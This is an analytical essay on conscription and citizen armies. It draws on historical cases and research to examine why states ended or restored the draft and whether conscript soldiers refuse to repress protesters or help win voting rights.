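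Neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a citizen army. Finland kept its large reserve when it joined NATO in 2023, and Ireland is neutral but relies on a small volunteer army.

Direct democracy probably explains more of the restraint on Swiss governments than the militia does. In August 1939 parliament gave the government emergency powers to rule by decree, which it used throughout the war and for years afterwards. Even with the militia mobilised, no army unit made the government stop. In 1949 citizens forced a vote on restoring the normal rules and won with 50.7 per cent, and the last emergency decrees lapsed a few years later.

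The militia may still have helped in ways that are hard to observe. A government that expects to need its citizens as soldiers has some reason to respect their votes. But Switzerland also divides power among seven ministers and 26 cantons, so its history can't show how much the militia contributed on its own.

The militia linked being a citizen to being a soldier, and for more than a century people used that link to argue that women should not vote because they did not bear arms. Swiss men gave women the federal vote only in 1971.

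Switzerland's small size is less of an advantage than it seems. About 1.6 per cent of its population is in the army today. The same share of the United States would be roughly 5.5 million people, more than four times its active-duty forces. A large country could train that many if it were willing to pay for it and to compel people to serve. Soldiers in a small country are perhaps more likely to know someone in a crowd they are sent to control. But Switzerland had fewer than four million people in 1918, and its commanders still found soldiers who had little in common with the strikers. Commanders in a larger country would have more units to choose from.

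## Why did many states end conscription, and why are some restoring it?

Most Western states ended conscription because their governments no longer expected to need very large armies, and several have restored it because they now fear a war with Russia. West German politicians defended the draft for decades as a protection for democracy, but even Germany ended it when the military need faded.

### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

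Before railways, armies had to find most of their food where they fought, so an army of millions would soon have starved. France first used trains on a large scale in war in 1859, in Italy. At about the same time, the telegraph made it possible to command much larger forces.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage tested how much this mattered in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. They measured the size of each great power's army, leaving out reservists and colonial troops, and divided it by population to get the share mobilised. Their main tests used 443 observations, each covering one great power in one year of war, and looked for changes within each country after three dates:

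| Change after | Why this date | Army size in wartime | Share of population mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | French Revolution | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859 | Railways in war | About 2.0 million more | 2.1 percentage points higher |
| 1970 | Effective cruise missiles | About 1.2 million fewer | 2.0 percentage points lower |

In the same study, each extra 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, wealth, literacy and democracy. The share of the population mobilised was about 1.3 percentage points lower in countries with cruise missiles, and about 3 points lower after the same adjustments.

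The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Governments that expected a war might have built more track, which would exaggerate the effect of railways, but research on the period suggests that few did. Onorato and his colleagues had no similar evidence for missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970. When the researchers controlled for whatever affected all the powers in the same year, the link between railways and army size held, but the missile result did not. Leaving out both world wars also noticeably changed the findings.

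Many political scientists credit the French Revolution instead. In 1793 the revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, a general call to defend the nation. They argue that nationalism made ordinary men willing to fight in numbers that kings could not have raised, and that France's enemies had to follow its example. Onorato and his colleagues reply that the levée was a brief emergency measure, and that Napoleon went back to a draft in which a rich man could buy a replacement. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, at least on paper, but Austria waited until 1868 and Russia until 1874.

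Both accounts may be partly right. The study, which used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, found no link between nationalism alone and army size, but it found signs of a link in countries with large railway networks. Patriotism may have made men willing to join mass armies, which could not be fed without trains.

Technology explains the general rise and fall of mass armies better than it explains when each country acted. Britain decided to rely more on nuclear weapons and then called up its last conscripts in 1960, before cruise missiles were effective. Germany kept its draft until 2011. The study's evidence that precise weapons led states back to professional armies is also weaker than its evidence on army size.

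### The end of the American draft

The United States drafted men for most of the period from 1940 to 1973, including almost 1.9 million during the Vietnam War. The war made the draft a major cause of protest, and student deferments made it look unfair. In his 1968 presidential campaign, Richard Nixon promised to end the draft, and in 1969 he appointed a commission under Thomas Gates, a former defense secretary, to plan a volunteer force.

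The Gates Commission concluded unanimously in February 1970 that the United States could manage without the draft. It calculated that a force of 2.5 million would need about 325,000 new enlisted men a year. About 250,000 were already joining for reasons other than the threat of the draft, so the services had to attract only 75,000 more, and about 1.5 million suitable men turned 19 each year. The commission relied mainly on higher pay to attract the extra recruits. It regarded the draft as a hidden tax on the men who served, but wanted a standby draft that only Congress could activate.

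Some critics argued, much as Trenchard had, that a volunteer army would develop its own values, lose touch with civilians and eventually threaten civilian control. The commission answered that the draft did little to prevent this, because career officers and sergeants, who were already volunteers, had the most influence on the army's outlook. Most draftees spent two years in the lowest ranks and then left.

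This was a reasonable answer about military culture, but it left out soldiers' power to refuse orders, which depends heavily on the lowest ranks because they are the ones who would have to clear a square of protesters.

The draft expired on 1 July 1973, and the critics were partly right about what followed. Young Americans with a parent who served are now much more likely than others to enlist. About three-quarters of members of Congress were veterans in the early 1970s, and fewer than a fifth are today, although much of that decline would have happened anyway as the Second World War generation retired. Even so, the volunteer force has not tried to take power in more than fifty years.

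### Why France and Sweden stopped

In the 1991 Gulf War, France had an army of nearly 300,000 but struggled to send about 12,000 ground troops because President François Mitterrand refused to send conscripts. In 1996 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced a move to a fully professional force that could fight abroad. The last French conscripts went home in 2001.

Sweden trained tens of thousands of conscripts a year during the Cold War. By the late 2000s it was training only a few thousand, because the government saw little risk of invasion and wanted units ready for missions abroad. Parliament voted 153 to 150 in 2009 to suspend compulsory service in peacetime, and the suspension took effect in July 2010.

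As armies shrank, the draft also became harder to defend as a shared duty. If the army needs only one young man in ten, the one drafted can fairly ask why the other nine are exempt. Germany had this problem for years before it stopped drafting men.

### The West German "citizen in uniform"

When West Germany created its army, the Bundeswehr, in 1955, many politicians feared that it would become a "state within the state", a phrase used to describe the army of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy. The Treaty of Versailles had limited that army to 100,000 long-serving volunteers, and many of its officers despised the republic. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in 1920, the army's leaders refused to send soldiers against them.

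Wolf von Baudissin, a former officer who helped plan the Bundeswehr, wanted each soldier to remain a "citizen in uniform". Soldiers could vote and stand for election. The law forbade them to obey an order to commit a crime, and they could complain directly to a commissioner chosen by parliament.

Supporters of the draft expected it to strengthen these protections by bringing new civilians into the barracks every year. Theodor Heuss, later the country's first president, called conscription the legitimate child of democracy. Echternkamp describes how the draft came to be seen as the best way to tie the armed forces to society, which made abolishing it seem taboo.

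German history gave this argument only mixed support. The soldiers who swore personal loyalty to Adolf Hitler in August 1934 were volunteers. But Hitler restored conscription the next year, and filling the ranks with ordinary Germans did not stop the army from fighting his war and taking part in mass murder.

West Germany also had a military reason for the draft. It had promised its allies an army of about half a million, far more than it could expect to recruit from volunteers. The Social Democrats voted against the conscription law in 1956, although many of them later defended the draft as a democratic safeguard. As long as the country needed so many soldiers, that political argument was not tested on its own.

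The end of the Cold War tested conscription in Germany. The civil-liberties group Humanistische Union estimated in *Zukunft der Bundeswehr. 14 Gründe für die Aussetzung der Wehrpflicht in Friedenszeiten* (1996) that only a third of each year's young men still did basic military service. Another third did civilian or other service outside the army, and a sixth did no service. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and FDP, later proposed shortening the term from nine months to six in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung wehr- und zivildienstrechtlicher Vorschriften 2010* (2010), which left little time to train anyone.

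Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, Germany's defence minister, soon went further and proposed suspending the draft as part of a plan to save money. DFG-VK, a peace organisation, argued that the proposal had less to do with money than with missions abroad, for which the existing army could provide only about 7,000 soldiers on average. If so, Germany's reasons were close to France's.

The political argument also faced a legal obstacle. The Bundestag defence committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2011), called conscription a serious intrusion on basic rights and said the state must regularly check whether it was still necessary and proportionate. President Roman Herzog had gone further in 1995, saying a democratic state could demand such service only if its external security really required it. By that principle, a closer tie between the army and society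 was a welcome effect of the draft but could not justify compelling anyone to serve.

Opposition parties on the left agreed that there was no longer a military case for the draft. The German Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) said that case had disappeared long ago, and Schäfer, Buchholz and Höger (2011) made much the same point for The Left in *Entschließungsantrag*. On 24 March 2011, the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, voted to suspend the draft from 1 July (German History in Documents and Images, *Aussetzung der allgemeinen Wehrpflicht beschlossen*). The last compulsory recruits had joined on 3 January. In a speech to parliament, the defence ministry (BMVg, 2011) defended keeping the draft's constitutional basis in case of dangers that nobody could yet foresee.

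By then the Bundeswehr had been loyal to the constitution for more than fifty years, so the fear that it would become a state within the state was much weaker. Germany could also keep the idea of the citizen in uniform without the draft, because the legal protections attached to that idea cover volunteers too.

Some of the old fear remains. In 2020 the defence minister disbanded one of the four combat companies of the army's special forces because of far-right extremism. A draft would probably not have prevented the extremism, since the unit consisted of professionals even before 2011.

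### Austria votes to keep its draft

In February 1934, Austria's volunteer soldiers shelled workers' housing in Vienna. For decades afterwards, the Social Democrats supported conscription partly because the attack had made them distrust a professional army. By 2013, however, they were campaigning for one, while the conservatives wanted to keep the draft.

In a national vote on 20 January 2013, just under 60 per cent of Austrian voters chose to keep the draft. Parlament Österreich describes the result as a clear confirmation of conscription. It was weaker evidence that Austrians wanted a check on their government, because ending the draft would also have ended compulsory civilian service, which supplied hospitals, ambulance crews and care homes with cheap labour. Polling found that this was a major consideration for people who voted to keep the draft.

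The government's plan of July 2026, set out in the Bundeskanzleramt's *Reform des Wehr- und Wehrersatzdienstes* (2026), would keep the six months of basic service and add three months of compulsory militia exercises, which men must complete within ten years. Pay would rise to €1,000 a month in 2027. If the number of conscripts in a year fell below 13,875 (7.5 per cent under 15,000), civilian service would automatically become two months longer. Service would remain voluntary for women.

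### The return of service

Ukraine ended its draft in late 2013 and restored it in 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea. Lithuania followed in 2015, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led more governments to act:

| Country | Earlier position | Latest change | Main rules | Approximate numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Suspended in 2008 | Restored in 2015 | Men, usually for nine months, partly by lottery | 4,000–5,000 a year |
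| Sweden | Suspended in 2010 | Restored in 2018 | Men and women, usually for 9 to 15 months | 8,000 a year |
| Latvia | Ended in 2006 | Restored in 2024 | Men, usually for 11 months, by lottery if too few volunteer | 4,000 a year planned by 2028 |
| Denmark | Never ended | Extended in 2025 and 2026 | Men and women, for 11 months instead of 4, by lottery if too few volunteer | 6,500 a year planned by 2033 |
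| Croatia | Suspended in 2008 | Restored in 2026 | Men, for two months | 4,000 a year |
| Germany | Suspended in 2011 | New voluntary service in 2026 | Voluntary, for at least six months, but men must register | 11,000 serving in August 2026 |
| France | Last conscripts left in 2001 | New voluntary service in 2026 | Men and women, for ten months | 3,000 planned in 2026 and 50,000 a year by 2035 |

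Some of these countries have not restored conscription. France and Germany are recruiting volunteers, and Denmark never stopped drafting people. Even where service is compulsory, the army usually accepts volunteers first and takes only a small part of each age group.

Germany has set up most of what it needs for a draft but has not drafted anyone. The government's original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), would have let ministers order compulsory call-ups by regulation with the Bundestag's consent. The version that parliament passed, *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (Bundestag, 2025), requires a new act for this outside a formal state of tension or defence. That act could use a lottery if there were more suitable men than the army needed, but only as a last resort. According to DBJR, a federation of youth organisations,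 the law passed by 323 votes to 272. Tobiassen (2026), who advises conscientious objectors, thinks it is really a law for recruiting volunteers.

Some parts of German military service are already compulsory. Men born in 2008 or later must complete a questionnaire about their health, qualifications and interest in serving, and can be fined for refusing. From July 2027 they must all have a medical examination, and the army had already summoned hundreds of men by September 2026, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026).

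The defence ministry had sent the questionnaire to about 153,200 men by mid-June, and 96 per cent of those past their deadline had replied, according to BMVg's *Neuer Wehrdienst erfolgreich gestartet* (2026). More than a fifth of the men who replied showed some interest in serving. The ministry had found places in 2026 for only about 530 people through the questionnaires, partly because around two-thirds of those interested were still in school or training. Most recruits still came through ordinary applications, which were up 24 per cent from a year earlier.

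More young people are also trying to avoid service. Militarnyi's *Numbers of Conscientious Objection Applications Rise in Germany Amid Expanded Bundeswehr Recruitment* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 applications for conscientious objector status in the first two months of 2026, compared with 3,879 in all of 2025.

Germany had 186,356 soldiers at the end of August, just inside its target range for 2026 (Grosswald, *Bundeswehr Personnel 2026*, 2026). On 7 November the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said recruitment was ahead of the legal target and no draft was necessary for now (Deutschlandfunk, *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg*, 2026). Two defence politicians from the chancellor's party, the CDU, replied that the army needed more people (Gaugele, *CDU kritisiert Pistorius-Äußerungen als „deplatziert“*, 2026).

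The long-term numbers support the CDU politicians. Germany wants more than 260,000 active soldiers and 200,000 reservists by 2035, according to the Bundesregierung's *New attractive military service plan passed*. To reach that target, the active force would have to grow by about 8,000 a year, but it grew by only about 4,000 in the year to August 2026. Unless recruitment improves a lot, the Bundestag will probably have to decide on a draft well before 2035.

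### Did any government want to limit its own power?

None of these governments appears to have restored or extended service to make itself easier to resist. The German bill cited the threat from Russia, the country's duties to NATO and the need for a wartime force of 460,000, including reservists. Lithuania, Latvia and Sweden also acted because of Russia and a shortage of soldiers. Denmark's government also cited equality between the sexes when it extended the draft to women.

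In a resolution passed with the German law, the Bundestag said the new military service was for deterrence, and credited *civilian* volunteering, for example in schools and care homes, with strengthening democracy and holding society together. In the 1950s, supporters of the draft had expected conscripts to help strengthen democracy from inside the army.

Austria's plan includes a week of lessons on democratic values and national defence for conscripts and young men in civilian service. It also praises the militia as a guarantee of stability and public order, which is nearly the opposite of valuing soldiers who might refuse to impose order. The plan would keep conscripts in basic service out of border policing so that they can concentrate on military training. This spares them work they may dislike, but leaves it to soldiers who have chosen the army or have finished basic service.

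A larger army could still restrain a government without being designed to, as the mass armies may have done, but these forces are much smaller. In the 1980s West Germany had nearly 500,000 soldiers, about 0.8 per cent of its population, and many were conscripts. Germany's force today is about 0.2 per cent of its population, and the 2035 target would raise that to only about 0.3 per cent. Taking volunteers first also keeps out many of the people most likely to question orders, as Swiss civilian service does.

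## Do citizen soldiers refuse to act against their own people?

Citizen soldiers have refused to support some coups and crackdowns, but a study of more than 36,000 protest events found no sign that conscripts are gentler than volunteers. Rulers can usually choose which soldiers to send, and many keep a separate force for crackdowns.

### Algiers and Tunis

On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. Their main force was a Foreign Legion parachute regiment made up of professionals, but most French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts. Two days later de Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey the generals. Conscripts in scattered posts heard him on transistor sets, and many then ignored or locked up officers who supported the coup, which collapsed within days.

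Refusal was unusually easy in this case. Each man knew that thousands of others had heard the same broadcast. The legal head of state had ordered them to disobey, so the men who followed the generals ran the greater risk of punishment. Many senior officers were also waiting to see who would win. The conscripts wanted to go home, while the generals wanted to continue the war.

The conscripts' refusal saved the government in Paris but did nothing for the Algerians they were fighting, who by then were French citizens too.

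Half a century later, Tunisian activists counted on conscripts to stay out of the uprising of early 2011. Yassine Ayari, an activist quoted by Cebul and Grewal, expected this because a draft lottery had picked the soldiers from working-class districts. "They are there just for a year, it is not their job," he said. The army did hold back, and *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) describes soldiers climbing out of their armoured vehicles to take pictures with demonstrators.

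Conscription may not have been the main reason the Tunisian army held back from repressing protesters. President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali had neglected the army and relied on other security forces, so army officers had little to lose when he fell. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, points out that the army held back even though some protesters had attacked the police and the ruling party. Later accounts also cast doubt on the popular story that a general had defied a direct order to shoot.

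In 2011, armies went onto the streets in six Arab countries, according to War on the Rocks' *Would the U.S. Military Repress Protesters?* The Egyptian and Tunisian armies held their fire, the Syrian and Bahraini armies attacked protesters, and the Libyan and Yemeni armies split. Egypt, Tunisia and Syria all had conscription, so conscription can't explain why the Syrian army acted differently from the other two.

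Ethnic recruitment better explains whether soldiers will act against their own people. Syria's ruling Assad family had given senior and sensitive posts to relatives and fellow Alawites, a religious minority, and sent trusted units against protesters who were mostly Sunni. Many soldiers deserted, but only after the crackdown had begun.

### Beijing, Kent State and Tehran

The Chinese government's first attempt to clear protesters from Beijing in 1989 failed. After it declared martial law on 20 May, crowds blocked the army's trucks, and residents brought the soldiers food and argued with them until they pulled back. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters. A court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison.

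The leadership spent the next two weeks making refusal harder. It kept soldiers away from residents, gave them only official news and assembled units from several parts of the country. Many of the men were recruits from the countryside with no family in Beijing. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into the city and killed hundreds. Xu's troops, under other officers, did some of the worst shooting. Croissant and his colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no whole unit changed sides.

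Grewal attributes the early restraint to peaceful protest and the massacre to the protesters' turn to violence. The second explanation is doubtful, because most attacks on soldiers came while the army was already forcing its way in. The two weeks of preparation probably mattered more.

The Ohio National Guardsmen sent to Kent State University in May 1970 were part-time soldiers serving close to home. Many were about the students' age, and some had joined the Guard to avoid being sent to Vietnam. Even so, 28 of them fired more than 60 shots in 13 seconds, killing four students and wounding nine. Investigators never established that anyone had ordered them to fire.

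The Guardsmen had come straight from duty at a truckers' strike, short of sleep and carrying loaded rifles. Protesters had burned down a campus building two days earlier, and the governor had called them the worst type of people in America. Soldiers need at least a moment's thought to refuse an order, and frightened men with loaded weapons may shoot before they think, as the recruits in Geneva did in 1932. A judge later acquitted the eight Guardsmen who were charged.

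Iran's government avoided the risk that conscripts would refuse by relying mainly on forces other than its conscript army when it crushed protests between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026. It acknowledged several thousand deaths. Later reports suggested tens of thousands, according to Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026). Iranian men owe one to two years of military service, and the state enforces this fairly well, although richer families often bribe their way out.

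The Basij, a militia whose members the government vets and indoctrinates, are usually the main suspects in the killing of Iranian protesters. Some reports also said the government brought in militiamen from Iraq. The regular army guarded some locations, and its support for the government did not visibly weaken. Most conscripts therefore never had to decide whether to shoot protesters.

South Korea's dictators used regional loyalty to get soldiers to act against their own people. In May 1980 Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had taken power, sent troops from his home region to suppress an uprising in Kwangju, in another part of the country, and hundreds of people died in the fighting. In 1987 the army was still conscripted, but protests broke out in every region and drew in the urban middle class, and the army did not act against them.

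### Israel's reserve pilots

In 2023 thousands of Israeli reservists threatened to stop reporting for duty if the government went ahead with its plan to weaken the Supreme Court. In July more than 1,100 air force reservists, including over 400 pilots, made this threat in a signed letter.

Unlike the soldiers in Beijing, the pilots lived at home, followed the news, knew one another from years of service and could organise openly. Much of their flying was voluntary, so they could stop without breaking the law, and few had a military career to lose.

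The threat had some effect. In March the defence minister publicly warned that the dispute was damaging the army, and the prime minister tried to dismiss him. Mass protests and a general strike followed. The government paused the plan, but parliament passed one part of it in July. The reservists returned to duty after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The Supreme Court struck down the law in January 2024.

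A few hundred pilots had leverage because the air force could not quickly replace their skills, whereas Madison had counted on large numbers of men. The pilots also used this leverage against an elected government, so people who thought the court plan legitimate could fairly see the threat as pressure from an unelected, armed minority.

### What refusing costs a soldier

Soldiers who refuse orders risk physical punishment and lost income, and their families may suffer too. *Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel, 2025), a review of research on disobedience, describes how protest movements have tried to reduce these risks. Iranians in 1978 and 1979 and Filipinos in 1986 gave deserters civilian clothes, food and shelter. Activists in Myanmar have used encrypted messages to contact soldiers who might defect.

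Conscripts have no military career to lose, and they have had less time than professionals to absorb the army's views and lose touch with civilian friends. Nennstiel concludes from this and from earlier comparisons that conscripts are more likely to refuse to act against their own people. But a threat to a soldier's family works as well on a conscript as on a professional.

Soldiers can also obey orders only in part. Pion-Berlin found that army commanders in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru moved their troops behind the police or had them guard roads and shops, away from the protesters. In Ecuador some soldiers faced crowds unarmed. Eighty soldiers were injured, and demonstrators captured 255. Partial obedience saves lives without an open mutiny, although the police who replace the soldiers may be violent.

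Protesters' tactics affect how soldiers show disloyalty. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that peaceful campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or stop supporting it. Soldiers are more likely to desert or join the other side during violent campaigns. A soldier facing a peaceful crowd can stay in his unit and do very little, while one caught in a war may have to flee or fight.

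Soldiers can sometimes prevent a crackdown without having to disobey. A general who thinks his men will refuse an order may not pass it on, because an open split could destroy his army. Researchers cited in Nennstiel's review have seen this even in generals who wanted a crackdown.

### Forty dictators who needed the army

Croissant and colleagues looked for cases in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded a dictator's removal, the police could not contain it and the dictator needed the army. They found 40 between 1946 and 2014. Armies used large-scale violence in nearly half of them. In most of the rest the army shifted its loyalty, either by staying in barracks or by openly supporting the protesters:

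| Army's response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with a known result |

Crackdowns often failed to save the dictator. But the country was a democracy five years later in only 26 per cent of the cases with a crackdown, compared with 80 per cent of those in which the army shifted its loyalty. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the countries, since an army may be more willing to abandon a ruler where democracy already has good prospects.

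The usual theory that citizen soldiers spare people like themselves fits these cases poorly. If it were right, crackdowns would mostly fall on narrow movements or on groups unlike the army. Yet in 15 of the 19 crackdowns, the protesters were diverse and not very different from the soldiers. The same was true in 19 of the 21 cases in which the army deserted the dictator, only a slightly higher share.

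How rulers chose their commanders mattered more. The army attacked protesters in 11 of the 17 cases where the ruler had picked commanders for their ethnic, regional or other personal loyalty, compared with 8 of the other 23. Armies with a record of serious human rights abuses attacked in 14 of 25 cases, and other armies in 5 of 15. Officers who have tortured people have reason to fear punishment under a new government.

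Creating a rival force did not make the army itself more obedient. Armies attacked protesters in 12 of the 28 cases where such a force existed, a lower rate than the 7 of 12 where none did, perhaps because regular soldiers resented their better-treated rivals. But these figures cover only the army's actions, and a rival force can do the shooting while the army stands by, as happened in Iran.

Specialisation among security forces may have a different effect from rivalry. Peace Science Digest reports an estimate that the likelihood of defection falls from 76 per cent to 14 per cent when an average country moves from minimal to moderate specialisation. Because the estimated drop is so large, its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

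Researchers often say that defections greatly help peaceful campaigns. Nennstiel cites an analysis of 80 such campaigns in which major defections raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 per cent. The figure comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, an influential book by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined the book's central claim that peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones. They found misreported results, and estimates that shifted when they made small, reasonable changes to the statistical model. These problems are a reason not to rely on the exact figure for defections, though they don't refute that separate finding.

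### What activists expect and what soldiers do

During the Hirak, Algeria's mass protests of 2019, Cebul and Grewal ran an online survey experiment to test whether conscription affects protesters' expectations. They reminded some respondents that the country's army consisted largely of conscripts. These respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They thought that officers might want to defend the government but that conscripts would resist an order to do so.

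The same researchers compared countries from 1945 to 2013. After controlling for other likely causes of protest and of conscription, they found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given country and year. Mass uprisings occur in fewer than 4 per cent of years under autocratic rule, so even a doubled chance is small in any one year. Countries with conscription also had larger protests, more defections and more successful campaigns.

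The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of countries, because countries do not adopt conscription at random. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2017), in *I Want You! The Determinants of Military Conscription*, studied more than 100 countries over 200 years and found that former British colonies are far less likely to draft soldiers. Comparing conscript armies with volunteer ones therefore partly means comparing other countries with former British colonies, which may also differ in their courts, police and habits of protest.

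Margulies and Johnson took more than 36,000 protest-day events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 from a large database of political events, and coded whether and how soldiers responded. Conscript armies were no less likely than volunteer ones to use violence, and governments were more likely to send conscripts against protesters.

Having a larger share of the population in uniform was weakly associated with less violence. In Good Authority, Margulies and a co-author attribute this to small, narrowly recruited armies being unusually violent, since large armies were not especially restrained. They also note that soldiers responded to only a small share of the protests but, in every kind of army, were quite likely to use violence once deployed.

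Both findings can be true if activists are mistaken about conscripts. Their mistake could also help explain why conscript armies go into action more often. If conscription encourages bigger protests, the police are more likely to lose control, and the government then needs the army.

Governments' choices could also hide some reluctance among conscripts. If rulers sent conscripts only when they were confident the men would obey, conscripts would appear to shoot as often as volunteers, even if most would rather not. But if rulers had distrusted conscripts, they should also have sent them less often than volunteers, and they sent them more often. The explanation is more plausible within a single army, where a government can keep doubtful units in barracks and send reliable ones, as China and South Korea did.

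The two studies also measured different things. In a daily record, a small march has the same weight as the day a dictator falls, and there have been few such days. Conscription might matter a good deal in those crises and still have no visible effect across 36,000 events. Cebul and Grewal's link between conscription and defections is consistent with this, but it is based on far fewer cases and compares very different countries.

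On this evidence, conscription probably encourages people to protest, and it may help protesters win over soldiers in a major crisis. But it is not a reliable way to stop soldiers from firing at an ordinary demonstration.

### When an appeal to conscripts works

Algeria's protesters chanted "the army and the people are brothers". To test whether this worked, Grewal recruited Algerians through Facebook advertisements for a survey during the protests. The final sample was 2,235 people who said they were current or former members of the military and who passed checks on their answers. Nearly three-quarters thought the military would refuse an order to repress the protesters, and about a tenth thought it would agree.

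Some respondents read a reminder of the chant before they answered. The reminder made conscripts about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint and volunteers about 8 points less likely, perhaps because it made volunteers think of how they differed from the crowd. Without the reminder, being a conscript made no difference.

The experiment had five groups of about 330 people, with probably little more than a hundred conscripts in each, so these effects are uncertain. The survey also missed people without internet access, who probably included the poorest and perhaps the angriest conscripts. And it asked what "the military" would do, because asking soldiers whether they personally would disobey could have put them in danger or led them to lie.

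Senior officers who saw the protests as completely peaceful were about 35 percentage points more likely to expect restraint. This difference was much smaller among other ranks. Reminding officers that opposition leaders wanted democratic control of the armed forces made them more likely to expect repression. The reminder had no such effect on ordinary soldiers, who gained little from the army's political power.

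Algeria's generals eventually abandoned President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who resigned in April 2019. Grewal (2019), in *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika*, argued that they could not have defended him even if they had wanted to, because nearly 70 per cent of the army were conscripts who might not have fired on protesters. That is plausible, but nobody ordered the conscripts to fire, and the generals may have been glad to drop a president who could barely move after a stroke.

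Algeria also had conscription in October 1988, when its army crushed riots and killed hundreds of people. The rioters' violence gave officers a justification for shooting. By 2019 the army had also fought a civil war, which followed its 1992 coup. Among soldiers old enough to remember the war, those who regretted the coup were less willing to see the army repress protesters again. Since Algeria had conscription in both years, conscription cannot explain why the army responded differently.

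### Conscript armies after a coup

Conscription does not seem to prevent coups, but it may affect what happens after them. *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?* examined more than 170 coups and found that conscript armies were significantly more likely than others to oversee a transition to democracy afterwards. The proposed reason is that a broadly recruited army is more likely to act in the wider public interest, for example by removing a dictator. Officers who want to keep power may also worry about whether their conscripts would cooperate.

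As with protests, countries that draft soldiers may differ in other ways that favour democracy. In any case, coups during mass protests have a poor record of producing democracy. Croissant and his colleagues could determine the outcome after five years in five cases, and only one of those countries was a democracy by then.

Egypt's conscript army refused to fire on the crowds in 2011, removed President Hosni Mubarak, and then allowed elections. Two years later the same army overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and Grewal describes how its largely secular soldiers fired on Islamist protesters.

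## Did mass armies win citizens rights or make wars rarer?

Even an army that obeys every order can limit a ruler if he has to make concessions to get men to serve, or if the public resents the risk to its sons. Governments with conscript armies tended to give more men the vote while at war. There is much less evidence that a draft makes governments slower to start wars.

### Votes in exchange for service

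Governments also rewarded conscripts in ways other than the vote. The first large public pension system in the United States supported Civil War veterans and their families, and the GI Bill later paid for the education of Second World War veterans. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments raised taxes on the rich during the world wars to make up for the sacrifices of the men they sent to fight.

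In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested whether governments extended the vote to repay soldiers or because they feared them. If governments were repaying soldiers, men should have gained the vote during wars, but if governments feared soldiers, wider democratic reforms should have come just after wars.

The researchers started with 9,480 country-years, each covering one country in one year, and dropped those in which all men could already vote. In the remaining 1,371, governments extended the vote to men of more social classes 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985. They used logit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, and adjusted for wealth, economic growth, urbanisation, inequality in landholding, income from oil and minerals, and earlier extensions of the vote. To reduce the risk of confusing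 cause and effect, they used each country's circumstances in the previous year.

Their estimates of the chance that a country would extend the male vote in a given year were:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the wartime figure for conscript armies differed reliably from the others. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a country with conscription would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with 6 per cent for a country without it. The result held when the researchers compared each country with itself over time, and when they allowed for wars that had just ended. But there were only 47 extensions in total, so the 11.9 per cent figure probably depends on a small number of reforms.

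Conscription did not make an authoritarian country more likely to become a democracy, even just after a war. This favours the explanation that governments extended the vote to reward military service rather than out of fear, although a frightened government might also decide that the vote was the easiest concession.

In Germany, men gained the vote without gaining control of the government. When the country unified in 1871, all men owed military service, and Otto von Bismarck let men over 25 vote for the national parliament. That parliament could not dismiss him, and Prussia, by far the largest German state, gave richer men's votes more weight in its state elections until 1918.

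Britain introduced conscription only in 1916, and in February 1918, while the war was still on, Parliament abolished the property requirements that had kept about four in ten men from voting. This fits well with the idea that men gained the vote in return for military service, but Britain had also widened the vote in 1867 and 1884, when it had no conscription.

Ingesson and colleagues also found no sign that conscription gives elected governments the protection from coups that George Marshall had hoped for. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in Chile's coup of 1973. The researchers suggest that officers' attitudes matter more than how an army recruits, because professional officers hold most of the military skill in a conscript army. On this evidence, the conscripts who defied the generals in Algiers in 1961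 were an exception.

### Who was left out

Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and votes for women. They had expected this because almost no country in their data drafted women. The result makes it less likely that a general wave of reform explains the link between conscription and votes for men. France called up about eight million men in the First World War but did not let women vote until 1944. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army.

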